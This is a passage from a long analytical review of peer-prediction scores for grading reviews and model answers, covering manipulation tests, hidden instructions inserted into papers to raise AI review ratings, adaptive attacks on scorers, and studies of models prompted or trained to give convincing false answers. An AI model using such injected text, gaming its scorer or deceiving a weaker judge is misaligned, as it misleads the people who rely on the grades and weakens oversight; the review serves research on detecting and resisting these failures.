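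The last two rows come from an appendix in which Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Llama model for preprocessing. Both scores then rose significantly in two of the three tests, by about as much as the judge's grades. The resistance in the first two rows therefore depends on the preprocessor used with GEM, and an editor who switches to another model has to test for resistance again.

Filler contains no judgement of the paper under review, so a good preprocessor should drop it. A weaker one might turn a polite opening sentence into a line that begins "The reviewer appreciates" and pass it to the predictor along with the real judgements. The reported results for GEM-raw, the version without preprocessing, could show how much this step contributes. But the values printed for its three manipulations are identical to those for its three degradations, which suggests a copying error.

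### The larger test of 2026

*Scoring Rules!* repeats these two manipulations on all seven of its datasets and adds slanted versions where they make sense. It tests hedging and exaggeration on the three sets of reviews and the two sets of answers, and positive and negative slants only on the reviews, for a total of 30 tests. The table shows the number of failures, with the number of tests in brackets.

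| Score | Filler (7) | Rephrasing (7) | Hedging (5) | Exaggeration (5) | Negative slant (3) | Positive slant (3) | All (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Statement-level score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 19 |
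| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 26 |

Hedging, in which a model replaced a review's definite claims with noncommittal ones, raised the grades that all four judges gave on all five datasets. Claude Haiku 4.5's grades for ICLR 2026 reviews rose by 0.59 standard deviations. A hedged review is close to the vague review that the editor wanted to pay less for, yet a reviewer would earn more for it under such a judge. Exaggeration, the opposite change, also raised the grades in 19 of 20 tests.

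Filler worked less reliably. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades by 0.14 on ICLR 2026 but lowered them by 0.77 on the smaller set of student reviews, where the padding may have been easier to notice.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 tests as a judge. TVD-MI and the statement-level score, which use the same model to answer their questions, failed none. Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from how these scores use the model, not from the model itself. Much of it probably comes from the subtraction, which a judge's grade lacks. The subtraction cancels any gain from polish or padding that makes a review look slightly more like every other review.

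GEM failed seven of the 30 tests, far fewer than the judges did, but six of those failures were on ICLR 2026 and the smaller student set. These are the two datasets that test peer prediction in the strict sense, because they use another reviewer's report as the reference. On their 12 tests, GEM failed six and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge failed seven.

The sizes of the increases differ much more than the counts do. On ICLR 2026, hedging and a positive slant each raised GEM by 0.13, and exaggeration raised it by 0.14. On the same reviews, a positive slant raised GPT-4o-mini's grades by 1.23.

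On the larger student set, filler raised GEM by 0.06, while deleting every other sentence lowered it by 0.46. A reviewer who left out half her points could therefore recover about an eighth of the lost score by adding filler. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, filler raised the grade by 0.30 and deletion lowered it by 0.59, so she could recover about half.

Some of GEM's failures may be due to chance. A score that no manipulation affected would still fail one or two of 30 tests at the 5% level. Outside ICLR 2026, GEM failed two tests, filler on the larger student set and exaggeration on the smaller one, which is about what chance would produce. The five failures on ICLR 2026 are too many to be explained by chance, although they are not independent because the tests all start from the same reviews.

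### Why a reorganized review can score higher

On ICLR 2026, GEM passed only the filler test, which leaves the original wording alone, and failed every test in which a language model rewrote the review. Hedging and exaggeration raised GEM almost equally. If hedging had raised it because the predictor was too confident, exaggeration should have lowered it. The more likely cause is the rewriting that all five changes share. Plain rephrasing, with no slant, raised GEM by 0.07, about half as much as the slanted versions did.

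The judges' grades show a similar pattern. On the larger student set, exaggeration raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades by 0.13 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.52, and plain rephrasing raised them by the same amounts. GPT-4o-mini also gave ICLR reviews higher grades after both a negative slant (+0.63) and a positive one. The slant tests therefore measure the combined effect of slanting and rewriting, and one would have to subtract the effect of plain rephrasing to isolate the slant's effect.

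GEM had passed the rephrasing tests on ICLR 2023. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer rephrasing is stronger. The earlier prompt mainly asked the model to improve the language, while the new one also lets it reorganize the review, as long as it adds no facts and keeps the reviewer's stance.

Suppose a reviewer mentions in her summary of a paper that the baselines are old. The preprocessor, which is instructed to discard the summary, may discard this complaint too. A reorganized version of the review puts the complaint in a separate paragraph under "Weaknesses", so it becomes its own item in the preprocessor's list. If the peer also complained about the baselines, the predictor now gives the peer report a higher probability, even though the reviewer knows no more about the paper than before.

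This explanation is plausible but untested. The two studies also used different models for GEM's preprocessing, GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026. The Llama results show that changing the preprocessor can by itself turn a pass into a failure. Scoring the 2026 rewrites with both preprocessors would show which explanation is right.

If reorganizing does work this way, an editor might not object, because a clearer review is more useful to the editor and the reviewer is recovering credit for a point she really made. But she is still rewarded for running her review through a language model, which takes a minute. The reward is small compared with what a judge would give for the same change. GPT-5-mini's grades rose by 0.17 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.25, and these were the two judges with the fewest failures.

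The statement-level score fell by 0.14 under the same rephrasing and by 0.19 under hedging. The candidate report isn't preprocessed for this score, but the model looks for support for one claim at a time, so a complaint in an odd place probably lowers the score less anyway. An editor would want the score to fall under hedging, because "may have some merit" supports a peer's claim less clearly than a definite statement does.

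### How much a clean record proves

A score that gave every review a 7 would pass all 30 manipulation tests but fail all 37 degradation tests, so the two sets of results need to be read together. TVD-MI failed 15 of the degradation tests, so it is less surprising that it also did not respond to filler. The statement-level score failed only three, so its lack of failures on the manipulation tests is stronger evidence that it resists manipulation.

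Noise also makes the test easier to pass. On news summaries, filler raised TVD-MI by 0.12, twice the increase that counted as a failure for GEM on the larger student set. TVD-MI still passed because its 95% confidence interval was wider, at ±0.13 compared with ±0.05 for GEM.

If rephrasing really raised each score by 0.07, the ICLR rephrasing test would detect the increase about 85% of the time for GEM, 75% for the statement-level score and less than 30% for TVD-MI. These are rough estimates calculated from the test's intervals.

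Pooling the tests gives a fairer assessment of TVD-MI. Its seven score changes under rephrasing average −0.06, with an interval of about ±0.05 if the datasets are independent. Its seven changes under filler average zero, with a similar interval. A general increase of 0.07 therefore looks unlikely, though TVD-MI could still rise on a particular kind of text.

Xu and colleagues used modest samples, with roughly 200 texts from each large dataset and only 50 from one set of summaries. When a rewriting request failed for technical reasons, their software kept the original text and counted it as manipulated, which pulls the measured effect towards zero. The paper doesn't give the number of these failures, which may be very small.

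A more basic limitation is that each test measures an average over all reviews. Suppose rewriting raises the expected score of half the reviews by 0.3 and lowers the other half by 0.3. The average change is zero, so the score passes the test. But a reviewer who could estimate the score of both versions beforehand would submit whichever would score higher, and would gain 0.15 on average. She might well be able to do this with GEM, because anyone can download the Llama model it uses as its predictor and ask another model to write likely peer reports.

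A score also passes if slanting a review leaves it unchanged, and a reviewer who wants to help a friend or hold back a rival can then slant her review without lowering her score. Robertson and Koyejo went beyond tone and had a model write reviews of ICLR papers that subtly misreported the experimental results. These averaged 0.893 on TVD-MI, compared with 0.901 for accurate reviews. Reviews that misdescribed the paper's method scored lower, at 0.758, presumably because the method helps identify the paper. When GPT-4o-mini judged the quality of the reviews without seeing the paper, those with the wrong method scored 0.913, slightly higher than the accurate ones at 0.909.

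### Patterns that reports can share

One earlier experiment found effects in the opposite direction to those above. Robertson and Koyejo made four crude changes to summaries of Reddit posts. They altered the case of some letters, changed the formatting, appended a run of meaningless characters and inserted short markers. Averaged over the four changes, TVD-MI rose by 0.07, GPPM by 0.32 and an estimate of mutual information similar to GEM by 0.21. The judges' scores fell by 0.13 when the judge was given the original post and by 0.18 when it wasn't. These raw differences are on different scales, so only their signs are comparable.

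The changes add patterns that two summaries can share, which is closer to coordination than to anything one reviewer could do alone. The TVD-MI results partly fit this reading. The run of characters is the same in every summary, so it should cancel when the editor subtracts the unrelated report, and it raised the score by only 0.03, which is within the margin of error. The inserted markers depended on the context and raised the score by 0.11, perhaps because summaries of one post could share a marker that other summaries lacked. But sharing can't be the whole explanation, because changing the case of letters raised TVD-MI by 0.07 without any marker.

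If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so Robertson and Koyejo also measured how well each method still separated good summaries from bad ones. Their measure is the probability that a pair of accurate summaries scores higher than a pair in which one summary is accurate and the other is lazy or misleading. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Before the changes | After each change |
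|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Estimate similar to GEM | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.62 |
| GPPM | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Judge that sees the post | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

TVD-MI lost some accuracy under every change but remained the most accurate of the four. This accuracy is stronger evidence for it than its good results on filler and paraphrase, which could partly reflect insensitivity. An insensitive score would not have separated the pairs this well. The experiment covers only short summaries, which are easier to match with their source than peer reviews are to judge.

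### Text aimed at the scoring model

All of these manipulations are fixed procedures that the researchers chose in advance. A reviewer could instead search for wording that raises the score under the particular model the editor uses. Researchers have studied this kind of search mostly for models that grade or rank texts directly.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tests language models that review scientific papers. It changes characters, words or the style of sentences in a paper and measures how far the model's rating moves. Some of these edits also change the meaning. For example, one edited sentence describes the discovery of "explicit" relations where the original said "implicit". A reviewer who noticed that might have good reason to change the rating, so a change in rating doesn't by itself prove that the model was fooled.

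*SafeReview* (2026) trains a language model, the attacker, to write instructions that are inserted into a paper as hidden text. A review model writes four reviews of the altered paper, each with a rating from 1 to 10, and the attacker's reward is the increase in the average rating over the original paper. Training makes the attacker more likely to write instructions that earned a higher reward than its other attempts on the same paper. The purpose is defensive, because a review model must be exposed to strong attacks to learn to resist them.

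*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds similar weaknesses in search systems, chatbots and reward models, which grade answers during the training of other models. Some automatic word-swapping methods produce nonsense that a human would easily spot. Swaps proposed by a second language model leave the text much more readable and still mislead the scoring model, so an editor can't rely on gibberish to identify manipulated reports.

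In each of these cases, the model that reads the hostile text also produces the grade. Peer prediction adds steps between the reading and the grade, which limit the text's effect. The next table is based on how the scores work, not on experiments.

| Stage that reads the candidate report | Scores that use it | What hostile text might do | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessor | GEM, GPPM | Add, drop or reword judgements in the list | The list must still predict a real peer report |
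| Predictor | GEM, GPPM | Change the probabilities of the peer's words | The log scoring rule |
| Matching question | TVD-MI, statement-level score | Produce a "yes" whatever the reports contain | Subtracting the answers for unrelated reports |
| Rating of each line | GPPM-Judgment | Produce a high rating for every line | Only the top of the rating scale |

If hostile text makes the model answer "yes" to every matching question, the reviewer scores zero after the subtraction, which is less than an honest review would earn. She gains only if the text affects the two comparisons differently. Under Judgment, text that produces the top rating for ten lines in the peer's list would earn 30 points, and the editor would subtract nothing.

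With token scoring, the predictor doesn't write an answer, so a reviewer can't dictate one. If the peer is honest, changing a review's wording can on average recover no more than the preprocessor and predictor lost from the original review, though that loss may be large.

Each review is also the peer report used to score another reviewer, so hostile text in it could affect that reviewer's score, for example by disrupting the step that splits a peer report into claims. A reviewer who does this benefits if reviewers compete for a fixed prize, but not if the editor pays for each score separately.

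### A test in which the attacker can learn

Xu and colleagues call for tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information. Such a test would optimize for the score, as a developer would when using it to train a model. The test could adapt the reward in *SafeReview* by replacing the rating with the peer-prediction score. The adversary would receive an honest review, submit altered versions, see their scores and improve over many rounds.

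The attacker must not see the peer report used for the final score, because it could copy the peer's criticisms into the candidate report and the score would rightly go up. It shouldn't see the paper either, because it could then add true observations that the reviewer missed. If it sees only the honest review, it can't add information about the paper except by luck, so the data-processing inequality applies and any lasting increase is an error in the score.

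An attacker can also seem to raise the score by luck. Suppose the score of one review varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 when the editor repeats the scoring. An attacker who tries 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score will seem to have gained about 0.19. The researchers would therefore have to score the chosen version again, with new peer reports and new unrelated reports. They should also test the attacker's methods on papers that were not used in its training, since a real reviewer would need methods that work on new papers.

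People would still have to read the altered reviews to find out why the score rose. The editor may be content to pay for the increase if the attacker has only put the reviewer's points in a better order, but she has a reason to change the score if it has made the claims vaguer, invented findings or added text that means nothing to a reader.

The most useful result would be a curve showing how much the score rises after 10, 100 and 10,000 attempts to raise it. A human reviewer might try a few versions of a review before the deadline, while a model in training can try millions. A score that holds up against ten attempts could be good enough for paying people but still unsafe as a training target.

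## What happens when language models write the reviews?

A reviewer who wants a good score for little work can give the paper to a language model and submit the review it writes, instead of searching for wording that fools the predictor. Unlike padding or rephrasing, this can add information, because the model has the full text of the paper. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't limit her gain.

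### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 against human reviewers

Lu and colleagues tested this with the ICLR 2020 papers from their degradation tests. They chose that year because reviewers rarely used language models then, so they could assume that people had written all the reviews. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each write full reviews of the papers. They then ran the same procedure for 500 draws, replacing the human review with a model's review of the same paper, using both GPPM and GSPPM, which adds the abstract to the prompt.

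| Replacement review | Score | Average fall | Standard deviation of the change | Pairs in which the human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPPM | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| GPT-4 | GSPPM | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPPM | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | GSPPM | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |

The last column is an estimate from the two before it, again assuming a normal distribution.

On average, both mechanisms score human reviews highest, GPT-4's second and GPT-3.5's lowest, and all four drops in score are statistically significant. But GPPM scores separate a human review from a GPT-4 review only slightly better than chance. Adding the abstract makes human reviews easier to distinguish from those of either model. For GPT-3.5, it makes the average drop slightly smaller, but the human review scores higher more often because the scores vary less.

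Averaging over papers helps more. If the changes are independent from paper to paper, a typical human reviewer's average over 20 papers would beat GPT-4's with probability 74% under GPPM and 95% under GSPPM, but few people review 20 papers for one conference.

GPT-4's review of the paper on symmetric functions shows why the abstract matters. The review praises the theoretical contribution, calls the single hidden layer both a strength and a weakness, and recommends more complex architectures and broader experiments. The predictor can anticipate much of this from the abstract, but probably not the human reviewer's main objection.

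Lu and colleagues assumed that the human reviews were better than the model-written ones. Their results fit that assumption but can't confirm it, because the peer reports were also written by humans, so a model gets no credit for pointing out a real flaw that all the human reviewers overlook. However, Lu and colleagues also cite a survey in which more than half of the participants appreciated GPT-generated reviews, and more than 80% found them more useful than the feedback of at least some human reviewers.

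### A ranking of models as reviewers

In the GEM paper, Xu and colleagues turned the comparison into a benchmark called GRE-bench. They had twenty models review 300 papers from ICLR 2023, prompting them for a summary, at least four reasons to accept the paper, at least four reasons to reject it, and open questions. They scored the results against human reviews with GEM, with GEM-S using the abstract, and with GEM-S using the abstract plus the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated.

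| Model | GEM | GEM-S, abstract | GEM-S, abstract and authors' own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.8 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.8 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 18.7 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.3 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

Several of the large models scored higher than the average human reviewer under GEM and under GEM-S with the abstract. With the longer synopsis, the human reviewers ranked first. The reviews and peer reports were the same each time, so the ranking changed only because of the choice of synopsis.

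Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat the contributions and limitations that authors state, while people leave many of them out to save effort. Peer reports still mention some of them, so a review that lists them all predicts the peer report better. The longer synopsis removes this advantage, and Claude 3 Opus keeps less than a quarter of its GEM score.

If this is right, an editor has to decide what to pay for before she picks a synopsis. She can read the paper's limitations section herself, so she may want to pay only for criticism that goes beyond it. A reader who sees the reviews but not the paper would be better off with a complete list of criticisms.

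The result could have other explanations, however. GPT-4o wrote the longer synopsis and may have picked out the same points that other language models would pick, so the synopsis would lower the models' scores more than the humans', even where a paper's authors had not stressed those points. The models were also given the captions of figures and tables but not their contents, which puts them at a disadvantage in judging experiments. Having people write the synopsis and giving the models the complete paper would test both possibilities.

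Some of the models may also have been trained on the peer reports they had to predict, which would favour them. The ICLR 2023 reviews were public before companies trained many of these models. Xu and colleagues point out that using new papers protects a benchmark against this problem.

The top of the ranking is more reliable than the middle. Larger models mostly beat smaller ones from the same family, and Claude 3 Opus came first under all three scores. But DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored below the smallest version of Llama 3.1 on all three. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Llama model for preprocessing, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from eighth to second of 18 models under GEM-S with the abstract. A bias towards the preprocessor's own family would also have raised its successor, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but that model fell from fifth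 to ninth.

### Comparisons with newer models

DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, is the newest model in GRE-bench, so the human lead under the longer synopsis is weak evidence about current models. Xu and colleagues proposed repeating the benchmark every year with new papers, which would show whether the lead has lasted.

Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *MMReview*, compared 21 models as reviewers, including Claude 4 Sonnet and a version of Gemini 2.5. They selected 240 papers from 51,881, favouring those for which a model's summary of the abstract differed most from its summary of the full text. This makes it harder to do well with a review based only on the abstract. They also gave some models the figures and tables, which GRE-bench left out.

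However, Gao and colleagues used BARTScore and an LLM judge, not GEM, to compare the strengths and weaknesses that the models wrote with human reviews. One version of BARTScore rose when Xu and colleagues deleted half of a review, and LLM judges often give a text a higher grade after a model rewrites it. A newer model could therefore do well on these measures by writing differently, without identifying more of a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

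*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tests how common this problem is by rewriting 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, into 4,044 versions that preserve their meaning. It scores the reviews on 29 measures of review content from four earlier works, all of which rely on an LLM judge. Scores on most of the measures change with the rewriting, and the results are largely the same with two different judges. A gap between human and model-written reviews on a measure that is sensitive to rewriting may therefore be partly a difference in style.

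The paper also uses a stricter definition of robustness than the manipulation tests in *Scoring Rules!*, which a score can pass because it is noisy. A measure counts as robust only if there is evidence that any change falls within a margin too small to matter in practice, such as 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. A noisy score fails because the interval around its estimated change is too wide to fit within that margin. Applying this test to TVD-MI would help distinguish true resistance to rephrasing from a lack of data.

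### When many reviewers use the same model

All the experiments so far compare the model's review with a person's. If the peer also used the same language model, the comparison has a more basic problem.

The theory assumes that two reports are independent given the paper. Writing W for the paper, the information that two reports share has this upper limit:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; W) + I(X; Y given W).

The first term is what the candidate report reveals about the paper. The second is whatever else the two reports have in common. It is zero for independent reviewers, so their reports cannot share more information than either reveals about the paper. Reports from two people who use the same model also share the model's errors and preferences, which the second term includes.

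Suppose some reviewers in the two-valued example copy a language model's verdict instead of reading the paper. The model is right 60% of the time and gives everyone the same verdict. Two copiers always agree, so their reports share 0.693 points of information, compared with 0.066 for two honest reviewers. Only 0.020 of the copiers' 0.693 points is information about the paper.

If the editor uses GEM with the forecasts that suit honest reviewers, a copier earns 0.31 when her peer is also a copier. When a copier meets an honest reviewer, each earns −0.02 on average. Copying therefore earns less than reading while it is rare, but more once over about 21% of the possible peers copy, even without counting the hours it saves. Unlike the reviewers who agreed on an odd sentence, copiers don't have to arrange anything with each other, because using the same popular product is enough.

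The usual defences do little here, just as they do little against deliberate coordination. A negative reference cancels only the complaints that the model makes about every paper, such as a request for more experiments. If the model misreads a table and two reviewers submit its complaint, their reports match each other but no unrelated report, just as they would if both reviewers had read the paper carefully and found the same real flaw.

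Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the GEM paper, warning that their method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score if every reviewer submitted a review by GPT-4o. This complicates yearly reruns of GRE-bench. New reviews are less likely than old, human-written ones to be in the models' training data, but more of them may come from the models that the benchmark is supposed to rank.

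Reviews written by language models may also affect results already published. GEM gave lower scores to reviews written from the abstract alone on ICLR 2023 but not on ICLR 2026. One possible reason is that more of the 2026 peer reports came from language models and therefore resembled these shallow reviews. This is a guess, because the two tests also used different models for preprocessing and for writing the shallow reviews. Repeating the 2026 test with peer reports from before 2022 would help check this explanation.

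How many people copy depends on the task. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk, used language models when asked to summarize texts. That is almost twice the break-even share in the example, but the figure can't be applied directly to peer review. The independence assumption fails only when reviewers take their judgements from the model, and a reviewer who asks it to correct her English still contributes her own.

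### Removing what the model would have written

An editor can also generate a review with the language model. If she then pays reviewers only for what two reports share beyond that review, a reviewer who copies the model earns nothing. GSPPM uses the same idea, but with the paper's abstract instead of a generated review.

Zhang and colleagues developed this method for labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. The editor first has a language model label the comments. To score a worker, she picks two comments that the model labelled the same way, say "toxic". The worker gains a point if her label for the first comment matches a peer's label for that comment, and loses a point if it matches the peer's label for the second. A worker who copies the model labels both comments "toxic", so her gains and losses cancel on average, whatever the peer does. An honest worker gains because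 she and her peer respond to differences between the two comments that the model missed.

Like TVD-MI, the score estimates the total-variation version of mutual information, but it conditions on the model's answer. These are the values for the example in which the model is right 60% of the time.

| Pair of reviewers | Shared information | Shared information beyond the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
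| Two honest reviewers | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| One honest reviewer and one copier | 0.06 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

Without the correction, the copiers earn most. With it, they earn nothing, and the honest reviewers lose almost nothing.

Real models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose the model gives its usual verdict on a paper 90% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise, and the editor and both copiers each ask it separately. The copiers still share 0.12 points beyond the editor's single answer. If she asks three times and uses every answer, this drops to 0.03.

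Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used 3,459 social media comments, which workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, for which people had stated a preference. Five language models each labelled everything three times. After the researchers accounted for one of a model's labels, its other labels still shared some information with each other and with the human labels. Two people's labels shared more, provided that the researchers had used the same model as the copiers. When the researchers used a different model, much more of the copiers' shared information often remained.

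One result resembles GRE-bench's. On the chatbot answers, GPT-4's labels initially shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. After the researchers removed the information that another set of GPT-4 labels could explain, the experts' labels shared more.

To test whether the score can identify copiers, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. On the chatbot answers, a genuine worker scored higher than a cheater 85% of the time with the new score and 70% of the time with the same score without GPT-4's labels. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the rate without GPT-4's labels was 43% or less, so that score usually ranked cheaters above genuine workers. On the three labelling tasks for comments, GPT-4's labels improved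 the rate by only one or two percentage points.

These conditions are favourable because the editor knew which model the cheaters used. But even when she had the model's answers to only half the questions, the new score beat the older one in all but one combination of dataset and model.

### From labels to written reviews

For written reviews, Zhang and colleagues propose using GPT-4 to turn each review, whether written by a human or a model, into a list of 19 values, which loses most of the detail. An editor could instead use GEM-S and put one or more model-written reviews into the prompt alongside the abstract. A reviewer who submitted a review from the same model would then gain little, just as she would by copying the abstract. If reviewers use several models, the editor could include a review from each.

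The guarantee would be weaker for reviews than for labels. It is strongest against what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. They consider it unrealistic for crowd workers to mix their own answer with the model's on the same question, because the workers would have to do the work before cheating. Many reviewers might mix in this way, by reading the paper, noting a few objections and having a model supply the rest. Zhang and colleagues prove that if two copiers' answers still have anything in common after the correction, mixing beats honesty in some cases.

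Conditioning on a model also lowers honest reviewers' scores more as models improve. If the model in the example were right 80% of the time, as the reviewers are, two honest reviewers would score only 0.12 points after conditioning on its verdict. At 95%, they would score 0.03, and the editor would have to pay about five times as much per point as without the correction to make reading the paper worth their effort. She might accept this, since she can get the model's opinion herself for almost nothing. But a reviewer who worked through a proof and found the same gap as the model would earn little for it, even though her independent check confirms that the gap is real.

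## Can the method judge and train models whose answers nobody can check?

A developer may have a language model that answers questions nobody in the company can answer. Like the editor, she has several answers and no answer key. She could ask another language model to judge them, but a judge weaker than the model it grades may accept false answers that sound convincing. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) replaces the judge with peer prediction, to both grade and train models.

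### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Several models answer the same question. One of them, the source, supplies the candidate report, and another, the target, supplies the peer report. The predictor, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert, is a separate and often much smaller model.

The predictor's prompt contains three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. As in GEM, the source's score is the increase in the log probability of the target's answer, here measured against a prompt that omits everything the source wrote. In one example, about a rule of evidence in court, the source's answer brings in a specialist in mind reading. The log probability of the target's answer is −309.0 without the source's answers and −325.4 with them, so the source scores −16.4.

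Each model serves as both source and target with every other model, and its score is the sum of its points as a source. Both prompts contain the question, so the question works like a synopsis, and a model should gain no points by repeating it. The procedure as printed also pairs each model with itself. The proofs leave these pairs out, but in the paper's worked example they account for 24.3 of one model's 33.8 points.

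### Why a better-informed model should score higher

In the slides for their conference talk, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle about how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because going around the large circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. Someone who understands this can guess that other people will say 3, but someone who says 3 has no reason to expect a 4. An informed source should therefore help to predict a less informed target, but not the reverse.

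Mutual information is symmetric, so with exact probabilities two models would earn the same score from being paired. The better-informed model earns more only when there are more than two models. Suppose one model always answers yes-or-no questions correctly and two others are right 80% of the time, independently of each other. The first model earns 0.193 points from its pairing with each of the others, and they each earn 0.066 from being paired together. In total, the first model earns 0.39 and the others 0.26 each. If only two models take part, any real difference between their scores must come from the predictor's errors or from pairing each model with itself.

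The honesty guarantee extends GPPM's guarantee for careful reviewers to many models. It assumes that all models and predictors share beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues also prove a version for differing beliefs, in which honesty comes within ε of the best strategy if there are enough models and predictors. For answers of up to 1,024 characters and an ε of one point, the formula requires about 1.6 million models and 1.6 million predictors if the two bounds on how much beliefs vary add up to 20 points. The experiments used at most 16 models and six predictors, so the theorem can't be used to support their results.

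### Judging models larger than the judge

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. Every question has an answer key, but the scoring doesn't use it.

For the main test, the researchers instructed some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. They then measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest. The answering models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the predictors and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's grades predicted honesty worse than random guessing. Peer prediction worked well even when the answering models were more than 100 times the predictor's size, and a 135-million-parameter predictor did better than a 7-billion-parameter judge.

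Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with MisleadLM, a model that became misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to lie. This test matters because a model told to lie may do so more clumsily than one that has learned which false answers people accept.

They suggest that small predictors work better because such predictors can't solve the question themselves and so depend heavily on the source's answer. An honest answer therefore helps them a lot, and a false one does more damage.

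Another of their tests fits this explanation less well. A model answered each question once under an honest prompt and once under a deceptive one, and they counted how often the honest answer scored higher. Averaged over six answering models, the rate was 70% with a predictor of 360 million parameters, 73% with one of 0.5 billion, 72% with 1.5 billion and 58% with 3 billion. Of two predictors with 7 billion parameters, Mistral reached 62% and Qwen 2.5 74%, the highest rate. The choice of predictor seems to matter at least as much as its size.

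A developer also wants to know whether an honest answer is right. The next table gives the correlation between each answer's score and its correctness, for answers by four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
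| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. One possible reason is that this predictor can often work out the correct answer by itself, so a source's correct answer adds little information, while a source's mistake suggests that the target may have made the same one.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. That can explain only part of the shortfall, because the correlation would still be 0.80 if half the answers were right and a normally distributed score separated them perfectly from the wrong ones. It also can't explain why the correlation changes sign.

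Scores generally track accuracy better when averaged over a whole field than they do for single answers. The correlation between a model's average score in a field and its accuracy in that field was 0.50 overall and above 0.75 in mathematics, physics and biology, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Larger Llama models also tended to score higher than smaller ones. These averages could help a developer compare models in mathematics, but the single-answer correlations are too weak to justify much trust in any one answer.

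She also has to choose a predictor. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. This needs far fewer known answers than ordinary grading, but it assumes the predictor will work equally well on questions nobody can check, which may be harder or of a different kind.

### Repairing a model that learned to deceive

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by training it on deceptive answers. To repair it, they collected new answers from four copies of Llama 3.1, one of which they had instructed to deceive, and scored them with a 135-million-parameter predictor. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which gave 120,000 pairs. They then trained the damaged model to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative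 to the other.

The original model answered 50.8% of the questions correctly. The table shows three degrees of damage and the accuracy after 6,400 steps of repair.

| Accuracy after deceptive training | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

This is a gain in accuracy, measured with answer keys that were not used in training. Training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less accuracy, although the judge was about 50 times larger than the predictor.

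The result is limited because most of the answers came from honest copies of the undamaged model. The score had to distinguish these from a deceiver's answers. The damaged model could then relearn what the original could already do, but it never exceeded the original's accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also say that this training has little effect on an undamaged Llama model.

They conclude that the score is robust to optimization, but they prepared all the pairs before training began. The model therefore could not try new answers, see their scores and learn what raises them. In a separate test, training with peer prediction raised a model's peer-prediction score, which by itself shows only that the model got better at scoring well.

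*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* involves no training. It has several models check another model's answers and scores the checkers with a version of mutual information.

### A training signal for mathematical reasoning

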